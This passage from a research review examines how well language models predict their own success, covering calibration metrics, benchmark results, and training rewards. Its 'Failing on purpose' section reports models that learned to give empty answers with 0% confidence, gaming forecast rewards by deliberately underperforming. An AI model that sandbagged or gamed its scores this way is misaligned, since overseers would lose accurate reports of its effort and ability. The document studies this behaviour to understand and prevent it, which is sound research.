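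The perfect inverse ranking depended on Mistral being 0.1 percentage points less accurate than Llama 3 Base, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 5,000 questions.

After the correction, the rank correlation is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli now claims only that accuracy doesn't predict how informative a model's confidence is, and has dropped the claim that the two are inversely related. Even the weaker claim is hard to establish with four models. Four of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so a result at least as negative as the one on TriviaQA would occur by chance one time in six. The 224,000 trials make each model's score precise, but there are only four scores to compare. Some grading errors also remain. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the improved grader rejected were correct, and this share differed between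 models by a factor of 2.4.

Changing the accuracy of a single model avoids some of these problems. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1, all four models became less accurate, but their confidence stayed about as informative about whether their answers were right for three of them, and became more informative for Llama 3 Base. This is partly to be expected, because a higher temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often, and the resulting errors are easy to spot from their low probabilities. Still, it shows that a model can get worse at answering without getting worse at recognizing its wrong answers.

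### Twenty models that keep or withdraw their answers

A larger comparison comes from Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*. He gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 524 questions in six parts that drew on different areas of psychology. In five of the parts, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The measure of sensitivity is:

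> withdrawal difference = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones scores 35 points. One that keeps everything scores 0.

Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and sensitivity as largely inverted. GLM-5 came first in accuracy and ninth in sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th in accuracy and second in sensitivity. But largely inverted rankings would produce a strongly negative correlation, and he reports a correlation of 0.16 and calls the two measures approximately independent. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The paper lists both ranks for 12 of the models, and the rank correlation for those is only −0.19.

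This slightly negative correlation comes from accurate models that kept nearly all their answers. Four Gemini models and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. They may have been unable to recognize their errors, or they may have doubted some answers but not enough to withdraw them, and the measure can't distinguish between the two. Among the eight models that withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, more accurate models tended to be more sensitive, with a rank correlation of about 0.55, though eight models are too few to establish that either. DeepSeek R1, which Cacioli left out of both rankings, withdrew over 90% of its answers, including on four parts where every answer was right.

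Accurate models also make few errors, so their sensitivity scores depend heavily on how they handle a few wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in sensitivity with an average of 39 points, helped by a score of 93 on one part. It got 86 of the 88 questions in that part right, so the 93 depends on what it did with two wrong answers. If it had kept one of those two answers, its average would have been about 29 points, putting it fourth. Cacioli asked each question only once, so there is no second run to show how stable such scores are.

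The paper cites the inverse ranking of the four open models as independent support for its own ranking, but the open models' inverse ranking disappeared when the grading was later corrected. The survey by Liu and colleagues also relies on the results from before the correction.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with little skill overestimate themselves the most. If the same were true of language models, weaker models would be worse judges of their own work, which would support (c). *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) made this comparison early on, after finding that models such as GPT-4 could be highly confident in wrong answers.

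*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weakest models were the most overconfident. Individual models were most overconfident about languages in which they performed poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog. The paper concludes that models show a bias like the Dunning-Kruger effect in humans.

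However, arithmetic alone can produce the same pattern, even if the models don't differ in self-knowledge. Suppose three models have accuracies of 40%, 60% and 90%. In the second row of the table, they all state 75% confidence every time, so their estimates contain no information about the models. In the third row, confidence rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of accuracy.

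| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Overconfidence if all state 75% | +35 | +15 | −15 |
| Overconfidence if they state 60%, 70% and 85% | +20 | +10 | −5 |

In both rows the weakest model looks the most deluded and the strongest looks modest. The reason is that accuracy A is part of the definition of overconfidence, C − A, where C is average confidence:

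> cov(C − A, A) = cov(C, A) − var(A)

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises unless confidence rises at least one point for every point of accuracy. The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which weaker models are more overconfident, therefore appears whenever confidence follows accuracy imperfectly, and we can't use it to tell models with no self-knowledge from models with a fair amount. The same calculation explains the hard-easy effect, in which models are more overconfident on harder tasks.

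The study doesn't rule out this explanation. Its discussion lists a purely statistical effect as one of three possibilities and leaves the question to later research. Its main correlations don't settle the question either, because they use a different quantity, the model's stated confidence minus its "relative confidence". To measure relative confidence, the researchers showed a model pairs of questions, asked which one it was more confident about, and turned its choices into scores using rating systems like those that rank chess players. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. These scores show which questions a model is more confident about, but not how many it predicts it will get right.

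The correlation between this quantity and accuracy was 0.775, so the difference between the two kinds of confidence was larger where models did better. The paper gives the same correlation and p-value, about 0.00000002, for the comparison across languages and the comparison across models. A p-value that small is possible with 37 languages but not with six models, for which a correlation of 0.775 would give a p-value of about 0.07.

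Better evidence for a real Dunning-Kruger effect would be finding that weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, on questions that are equally hard for each model. Measuring only the gap between average confidence and accuracy can even make the stronger model look worse. In Nazzal's medical test, GPT-4.1 nano and the much newer and larger GPT-5.5 had nearly the same average confidence, 78% and 79%. GPT-5.5 got every answer right, so it was underconfident by 21 points, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1 nano.

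### Larger and newer models

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models generally score better on self-monitoring, but they warn that this rests on few data points. The studies mostly cover either models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size. Reasoning models break the pattern. In some families, the smallest reasoning model best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, although the study that found this used only digit-manipulation tasks.

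Results differ between model families. Forecasts improved with capability in the Claude family that Barkan and colleagues tested, but not in the GPT or Llama families. In one part of the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, sensitivity rose with size for GPT-5.4 (17, 22 and 28 points), fell for Qwen (30, 22 and 11) and stayed flat for Gemma. The Qwen decline is doubtful because the largest of the three models is a specialized coding model. The decline also disappears when scores are averaged over five parts (30, 23 and 31).

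Question format may also matter. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models became much better calibrated when the prompt included wrong alternatives to the correct answer, while smaller models still had difficulty giving meaningful estimates.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared accuracy and calibration across many models, measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. Accuracy and calibration were uncorrelated in the settings where the paper's theory predicts good calibration. In settings where models were overconfident, the two had little correlation beyond what is mathematically unavoidable, since a model that is 90% accurate can be overconfident by at most 10 points, while one that is 30% accurate can be overconfident by up to 70. Underconfident models became better calibrated only as they approached perfect accuracy.

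#### Humanity's Last Exam

Results on public leaderboards seem much more favorable to the idea that more capable models predict themselves better. On Humanity's Last Exam, models state their confidence in each answer. Scale Labs uses this to compute a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026. The last column, added here, is the sum of the two scores.

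| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34% | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84 |

More accurate models have lower calibration errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But if an overconfident model always states the same confidence, its accuracy and calibration error add up to that confidence. In the table, these sums range from 80 to 96 and don't rise or fall steadily with accuracy. We would therefore see roughly the same results if each model always stated the same confidence, somewhere from 80% to 96%, and the better models just got more questions right. The table doesn't prove that this happened, but it gives no reason to think that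 the better models know more about their own errors.

Mistakes in the answer key may add to the errors, because a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated on an easier test. In a comparison on chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), its accuracy and average confidence were both 84%, and its ECE was only 0.027. The paper infers that reliable confidence currently requires a very large and capable model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is also highly capable, and its confidence in the same comparison stayed near the top of the scale. Opus's results on the two tests would also fit a model that gives about 80% confidence on most questions, which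 would be close to its accuracy in chemistry but far above its accuracy on the exam.

#### Guessing or declining

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), another leaderboard, tests models on difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that made the test, attributed Anthropic's overall lead to its models' low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions to high accuracy.

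Since then, higher accuracy has still not reliably meant a lower hallucination rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By August, Claude Fable 5 led in accuracy with 65%. The benchmark's overall index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so Fable 5's index of 43 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined 13%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it therefore answered about 63% wrongly instead of declining. This hallucination rate was almost the same as Grok 4's nine months earlier, although the highest accuracy had risen by 26 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions a stronger model fails to answer correctly are probably harder.

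MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the August results, at 1%. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't show that a model can predict which questions it would get right. To test that, researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

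#### Too few errors to judge

As models improve, older tests also become less able to show whether they recognize their errors. Nazzal compared five GPT models on the 108 medical trials with a definite answer:

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71% | 31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94% | 6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 6 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 4 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

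The weakest model had the lowest AUROC, but AUROC didn't rise steadily with accuracy. The next three models made only four to six errors each, so the differences between their scores mean little. GPT-5.5 has no score because it made no errors to separate from its correct answers. If obvious errors disappear first as a model improves, the remaining ones may be harder to detect. A more capable model could then have a lower AUROC even if it had become a better judge of its work.

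### Checking answers and producing them

People often find it easier to check a solution than to produce one. Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that checking also improves faster than producing as models grow. They based this on finding that keeping only answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy more for larger models. If so, larger models would become steadily better at catching their own mistakes.

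But this gain also depends on how often the answers are right. Suppose a checker always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, however good the model that produces them:

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, yet the gain more than doubles as accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, and then shrinks. Checking did improve in the 2022 experiments, since the larger models were better judges by other measures too, but the growing gain doesn't show that it improved faster.

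As models become more capable, their answers also become harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o as the only checker and varied the model that wrote the answers. Checking helped a lot when the answers came from weak or medium-strength models, which fits the earlier finding that smaller models' answers are easier to sort into right and wrong. When a model reviews its own work, the added difficulty can cancel out its improvement at checking.

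It isn't clear that models are better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. Substituting a solution back into an equation is easier than solving it, but someone who doesn't know who wrote a novel may have no way to check a proposed author. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier study that found no advantage for checking when a Qwen 2 model answered Natural Questions. The paper attributes that result to facts that are well covered in training text, and maintains that the advantage exists for facts in general. It also cites work on a different class of task in which models were better at producing outputs than at judging them. Another proposal it cites is that the two abilities converge when a model repeatedly trains to improve itself.

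The more attempts a model makes at a task, the more likely it is that at least one is right, but this only helps if something can identify the right one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that most ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few attempts. Its own method, which combines the scores of many imperfect checkers, came closer to what a perfect checker would achieve. Because this improvement came from pooling several models' judgments, it is weak evidence about whether any one of them had become better at judging itself.

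## How training moves the prediction and the performance separately

Comparing models can't show whether self-prediction depends on competence, because any two models differ in many other ways. Training a single model comes closer to an experiment, since researchers can reward it for solving more tasks or for predicting its success accurately, and then measure how the other ability changes.

### Rewarding performance

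Developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to produce responses that people prefer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF had left their models' answer probabilities badly miscalibrated. One correction largely repaired this on three different sets of questions. They raised the temperature T from 1 to 2.5, which spreads the probability more evenly over the options:

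> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for option i. If a model assigns 99% probability to one of two options at a temperature of 1, it assigns that option 86% at 2.5. The correction changes the model's confidence without changing which option it favors. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

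Later studies found the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1. Putting the questions in the chat format assistants normally use added another 2.7 points of error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that nearly all models without instruction tuning were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Reasoning before answering also disturbed calibration, making such models underconfident on math questions.

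#### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers now train reasoning models mostly on problems that a program can grade. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages guessing, because a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models often stop refusing questions after such training and attempt far more of them.

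Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, explain the overconfidence mathematically. A model earns the maximum reward if it puts all its probability on a single correct response, which makes it look certain. A model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much, so the reward doesn't require certainty, contrary to their claim that every optimal solution puts all the probability on one response.

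The table shows the confidence two models stated before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards. The Qwen3-8B results are averages over five sets of competition problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The last two rows show how the model trained on HotpotQA did on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math, before | 46% | 0.44 | 90% | 0.61 |
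| Qwen3-8B, math, after | 57% | 0.37 | 95% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math, before | 56% | 0.39 | 95% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math, after | 73% | 0.26 | 99% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, before | 40% | 0.53 | 93% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, after | 63% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other datasets, before | 53% | 0.40 | 93% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other datasets, after | 54% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.50 |

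For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), and this sum rose in every case. On the kind of task used in training, ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

Discrimination (AUROC) fell to about chance level in all four comparisons. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 to 100%. So the models became better at the tasks, but their confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, a problem recalibration can't fix.

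Ma and colleagues also measured confidence by the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to its own response, which rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On this measure, ECE again fell, from 0.31 to 0.25, and AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. But they report greater overconfidence, because a version of ECE that covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Their formula for this version cannot exceed the ordinary ECE, so they probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.

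The trained model's math solutions still contained information about which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to read these solutions and predict whether they were correct. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the trained model's own stated confidence.

### Rewarding the prediction

Training a probe leaves the model's performance unchanged. When the model states the estimate itself, researchers can limit the training to that part of the response. Damani and colleagues tried this with a model already trained for accuracy on HotpotQA. They rewarded it for a low Brier score, but trained only the text after its answer, where it assessed its uncertainty and stated its confidence.

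ECE dropped from 0.37 to 0.08, while accuracy stayed almost the same (62.0%, compared with 63.0%). AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The model mostly learned how often it was right, and learned very little about which answers were right.

#### Agents that learn which tasks they fail

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applied the idea to multi-step tasks. The agent, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), did the household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed.

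In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The outcome of an attempt, Y (1 or 0), serves as the label for every step of that attempt. If a run fails after 30 steps, the training therefore scores all 30 confidence statements against 0, including any that the agent made while the run was going well. In the basic version, the score for a stated confidence c is:

> confidence reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

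This is a Brier score turned into a reward. The training then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

> credit for a step = (Y − average Y) + (step reward − average step reward)

The step reward consists of the confidence reward, a small bonus for stating the confidence in the required format, and another that discourages extreme or uniform estimates. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. This kind of training needs the six attempts anyway, so the labels take no extra work.

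The researcher tested four variants of the confidence reward:

| | Untrained | After training, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

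Calibration improved greatly, while the success rate stayed about the same. A control agent trained without the confidence reward kept an expected calibration error of 0.43, so the improvement came from the confidence reward.

Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8 and 16%. Always predicting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, as good as the worst of the four variants. In the first three steps, where 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.161 for always predicting that base rate.

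The higher AUROCs show that the agent learned more than the base rate. Before training, in a test where it always gave its most probable reply, it put its chance of success at 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimates partly distinguished the tasks it tends to solve from those it tends to fail. But it did not get detectably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step of that task, which teaches it about the task but not about the differences between attempts.

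In a second text-based world, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at the start of a run at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, but the advantage disappeared over the whole run. Its success rate also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. Because the training also rewarded success, this rise doesn't show that better self-prediction improved performance.

### Rewarding both at once

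If a reward covers the whole response, including the work itself, a model can improve its forecasts by changing the outcome. Suppose an agent's best attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the agent honestly states p. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p), so a reward based only on the Brier score is worth:

> Brier reward = −p(1 − p)

The average reward is 0 when either success or failure is certain. An agent with a 60% chance of success earns −0.24 on average if it tries. If it fails on purpose and predicts failure, it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

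Damani and colleagues add 1 point for a correct answer. With an honest forecast, the expected reward becomes:

> success − Brier = p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² always increases with p, the better attempt always earns more. The weights matter, however. If the Brier score counts twice, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. Adding a logarithmic score instead gives:

> success + log = p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

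This is negative when p is below about 65%. A model that deliberately fails and forecasts 0% scores 0 under all these rewards, so in these ranges it scores higher than it would with an honest attempt.

| Best chance of success | Brier alone | Success − Brier | Success − 2 × Brier | Success + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
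| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a general test for whether a reward that encourages honest forecasts could also favor deliberate failure. It never does if a right answer with a confidence near 0% earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. Success minus the Brier score passes, because both answers earn 0. If the Brier score is subtracted twice, the reward fails the test, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong answer earns 0.

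Their analysis also explains why rewarding success minus the Brier score works. This reward is equivalent to offering the agent a bet on its own success at every possible odds. Stating 70% confidence means accepting every bet that breaks even at a 70% chance of success or lower. The agent can decline bad bets by stating a low confidence, and a higher chance of success makes every accepted bet more valuable, so it never gains by lowering its chance of success.

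#### Results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combined reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs and on the six other datasets.

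| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Success only, confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Success − Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward greatly improved the predictions and hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA. On math, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy at 72.7% compared with 72.9% for the success-only reward. Most of the gain came from the reward, since asking the success-only model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

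Discrimination improved less than ECE did. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 62%. The method also worked less well on the newer Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

#### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues report a larger drop in performance. Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems after training with the success-only reward, but 32.8% after training with the combined reward. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. When an overconfident model's more confident responses are also more often right, training can lower its average confidence by making those responses rarer, but this also makes right answers rarer.

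The combined reward led to higher accuracy than the success-only reward on the three easier of their five math sets and lower accuracy on the two hardest, which have only 30 problems each. Over all five sets, accuracy was 56.5% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the success-only reward. The shape of p² may explain this pattern. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the combined reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either change adds 0.10 to the success-only reward. The combined reward therefore rewards improvement less on problems that the model mostly fails. Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested rises even more slowly when the chance of success is low. It passes their test, but accuracy on the easiest group of questions in DeepMath, a math dataset, was 33% with it, compared with 53% with the success-only reward. It caused no comparable loss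 on their other datasets, so this explanation is tentative.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues apply the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the stated confidence. They compare that confidence with a mixture of the attempt's own result and the success rate of all eight attempts at the problem. Accuracy over the five sets was 60.8% with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 57.3% and 0.26 without the separation.

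*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in math and code. Its method computes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly toward the outcome, so the model doesn't have to find a good confidence value by trial and error. The method also uses these confidence estimates when training the answers, giving more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes. Any gain in accuracy may come from this weighting, so the result doesn't show that a model that is better at predicting its own success is automatically better at the task.

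### Failing on purpose

Researchers have observed that training a model to forecast its own success can lead it to give up on the task, which makes its forecast of failure correct. Damani and colleagues took a HotpotQA model that they had already trained to answer correctly, then trained its whole response on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0%. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

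They also tested the logarithmic score on an invented task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions mentioned that it could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence, so it didn't have to discover this option. With success minus Brier, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.22. With success plus log, it chose the invalid answer nearly every time, which again gave perfect scores and no correct predictions.

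On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy only slightly, to 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure. But these test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing could still have scored 59.5%.

To look for such selective failure, Tan and colleagues split the questions by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each dataset, including a version of HotpotQA with two random paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

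| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 95% | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Success − Brier | 95% | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Success − 2 × Brier | 95% | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Success + log | 94% | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results mostly fit the derivation. Success minus Brier, which never favors failure, left accuracy nearly unchanged. When the Brier score counted twice, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions of the reduced HotpotQA and more than half on the hard ones, where its chance of success was more often below 50%. The logarithmic reward, which favors failure over a wider range, reduced accuracy more.

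However, an incentive to fail doesn't always make a model fail. The model solved only about a third of hard BigMath questions, yet its accuracy didn't fall when the Brier score had double weight. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that never tries giving up won't learn that doing so raises its reward. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the incentive leads to failure, and leave that to future work.

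The failures were also easy to see. The model gave replies such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which looks more like excess caution than a hidden attempt to do badly. These experiments used small models and rewards that favor failure, and they don't show that agents in ordinary use fail on purpose.

They do show that a forecast score is not by itself evidence of effort or skill when the forecaster controls the outcome. This is also true of the fairer measures. Model S, for example, has an 80% chance on fifty tasks and a 20% chance on the other fifty, and it states these chances exactly. Suppose it gives up on the second group and predicts 0% there:

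| | Tasks solved | ECE | Brier | Gain over base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S tries every task | 50 | 0 | 0.16 | 36% | 0.80 |
| Model S gives up on the harder half | 40 | 0 | 0.08 | 67% | 0.92 |

The model solves ten fewer tasks, but every measure of its self-prediction stays perfect or improves. A researcher who sees only the forecast scores would mistake this for better self-knowledge. Reporting the success rate alongside those scores would reveal the loss. Scoring the model's forecasts on already recorded runs would remove its incentive to make outcomes match its forecasts, because it could no longer change the outcomes.

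## Using self-predictions to abstain, to route work and to compare agents

A delegator can use a model's estimates of its own success if they improve a decision, even without knowing whether they come from self-knowledge or a general sense of task difficulty. Some decisions only require the estimates to rank tasks correctly by the model's chance of success, while others require accurate probabilities. To choose between agents, a delegator needs a given probability to mean the same thing for each agent.

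### Declining the least promising tasks

Abstention is the least demanding use of the estimates, because they only have to separate one model's successes from its failures. The model declines the tasks with its lowest estimates and does the rest. Suppose a model would solve 50 of 100 tasks. It states a 90% chance of success on 30 tasks and would solve 27 of them, 80% on 40 tasks and would solve 20, and 70% on 30 tasks and would solve 3. In the table, coverage is the share of tasks the model keeps. The last two columns show its score when each success earns 1 point and each failure loses either 1 point or 3.

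| Tasks kept | Coverage | Accuracy | Points, failure costs 1 | Points, failure costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% | 0 | −100 |
| 80% and above | 70% | 67% | 24 | −22 |
| 90% only | 30% | 90% | 24 | 18 |

Accuracy rises as coverage falls, even though two of the three stated values are far too high, but those errors make it harder to choose a cut-off. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 3, a task is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 75%. A delegator who applied that rule to the stated values would keep the group with a stated 80% chance and lose 22 points overall. Only half of those tasks succeed, and a delegator who knew this would drop the group and earn 18 points.

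Ren and colleagues also found that risk scores were poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking when models made predictions from tables of data. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, and on many tasks a model's scores were consistently too high or too low. Predictions with more extreme scores still tended to be more accurate, but mostly on tasks the model was already good at. Abstention may therefore work worst on tasks the model is bad at, where users need it most.

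The possible gain in accuracy is large. In the experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 83% of the MATH problems correctly, and a probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.85. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, declining the lowest-scoring fifth of problems would raise accuracy on the rest to about 91%. In the hard-task experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, sorting by confidence raised GPT 5.2 mini's average accuracy by 20 points, but sorting by benchmark alone would have raised it about as much.

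Moran and Whiting list abstention among the practices that assume stated confidence is informative. They also find that differences in confidence between models barely predict which model will be right. This finding isn't evidence against abstention, because a model that only recognizes questions that are hard for every model can still decline them.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

Estimates can also guide how many attempts each question gets. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested in their work on capability calibration, a question counts as solved if at least one attempt is right, and the number of attempts per question is fixed before the model answers anything. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a question already has k attempts, one more adds:

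> gain = p(1 − p)ᵏ

The best plan gives each attempt in turn to the question with the highest gain. Suppose three questions have success rates of 90%, 30% and 2%, and there are six attempts to divide:

| | Attempts at 90% | Attempts at 30% | Attempts at 2% | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.54 |
| Highest gain first | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.75 |

The extra attempts go to the middling question, because the model hardly needs them on the easy one and they add little to its chances on the hardest. This use requires accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of the questions. If the model also states 90% for the middling question, the same rule gives each question two attempts, which removes the advantage.

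Yang and colleagues compared several sources of estimates for GPT-OSS-20B on 500 competition problems. Success rates measured over many attempts gave the best results at every budget. A probe consistently did better than splitting the budget equally, and the model's stated confidence did about as well as the probe. With other models and problems, both usually did better than an equal split.

Using the outcome of a single attempt as the estimate did worse than using the measured success rates. A wrong answer sets p to 0, so the formula gives the question no attempts, even if the model would have solved it on the next try. Finding out the outcome also uses up one of the attempts to be allocated.

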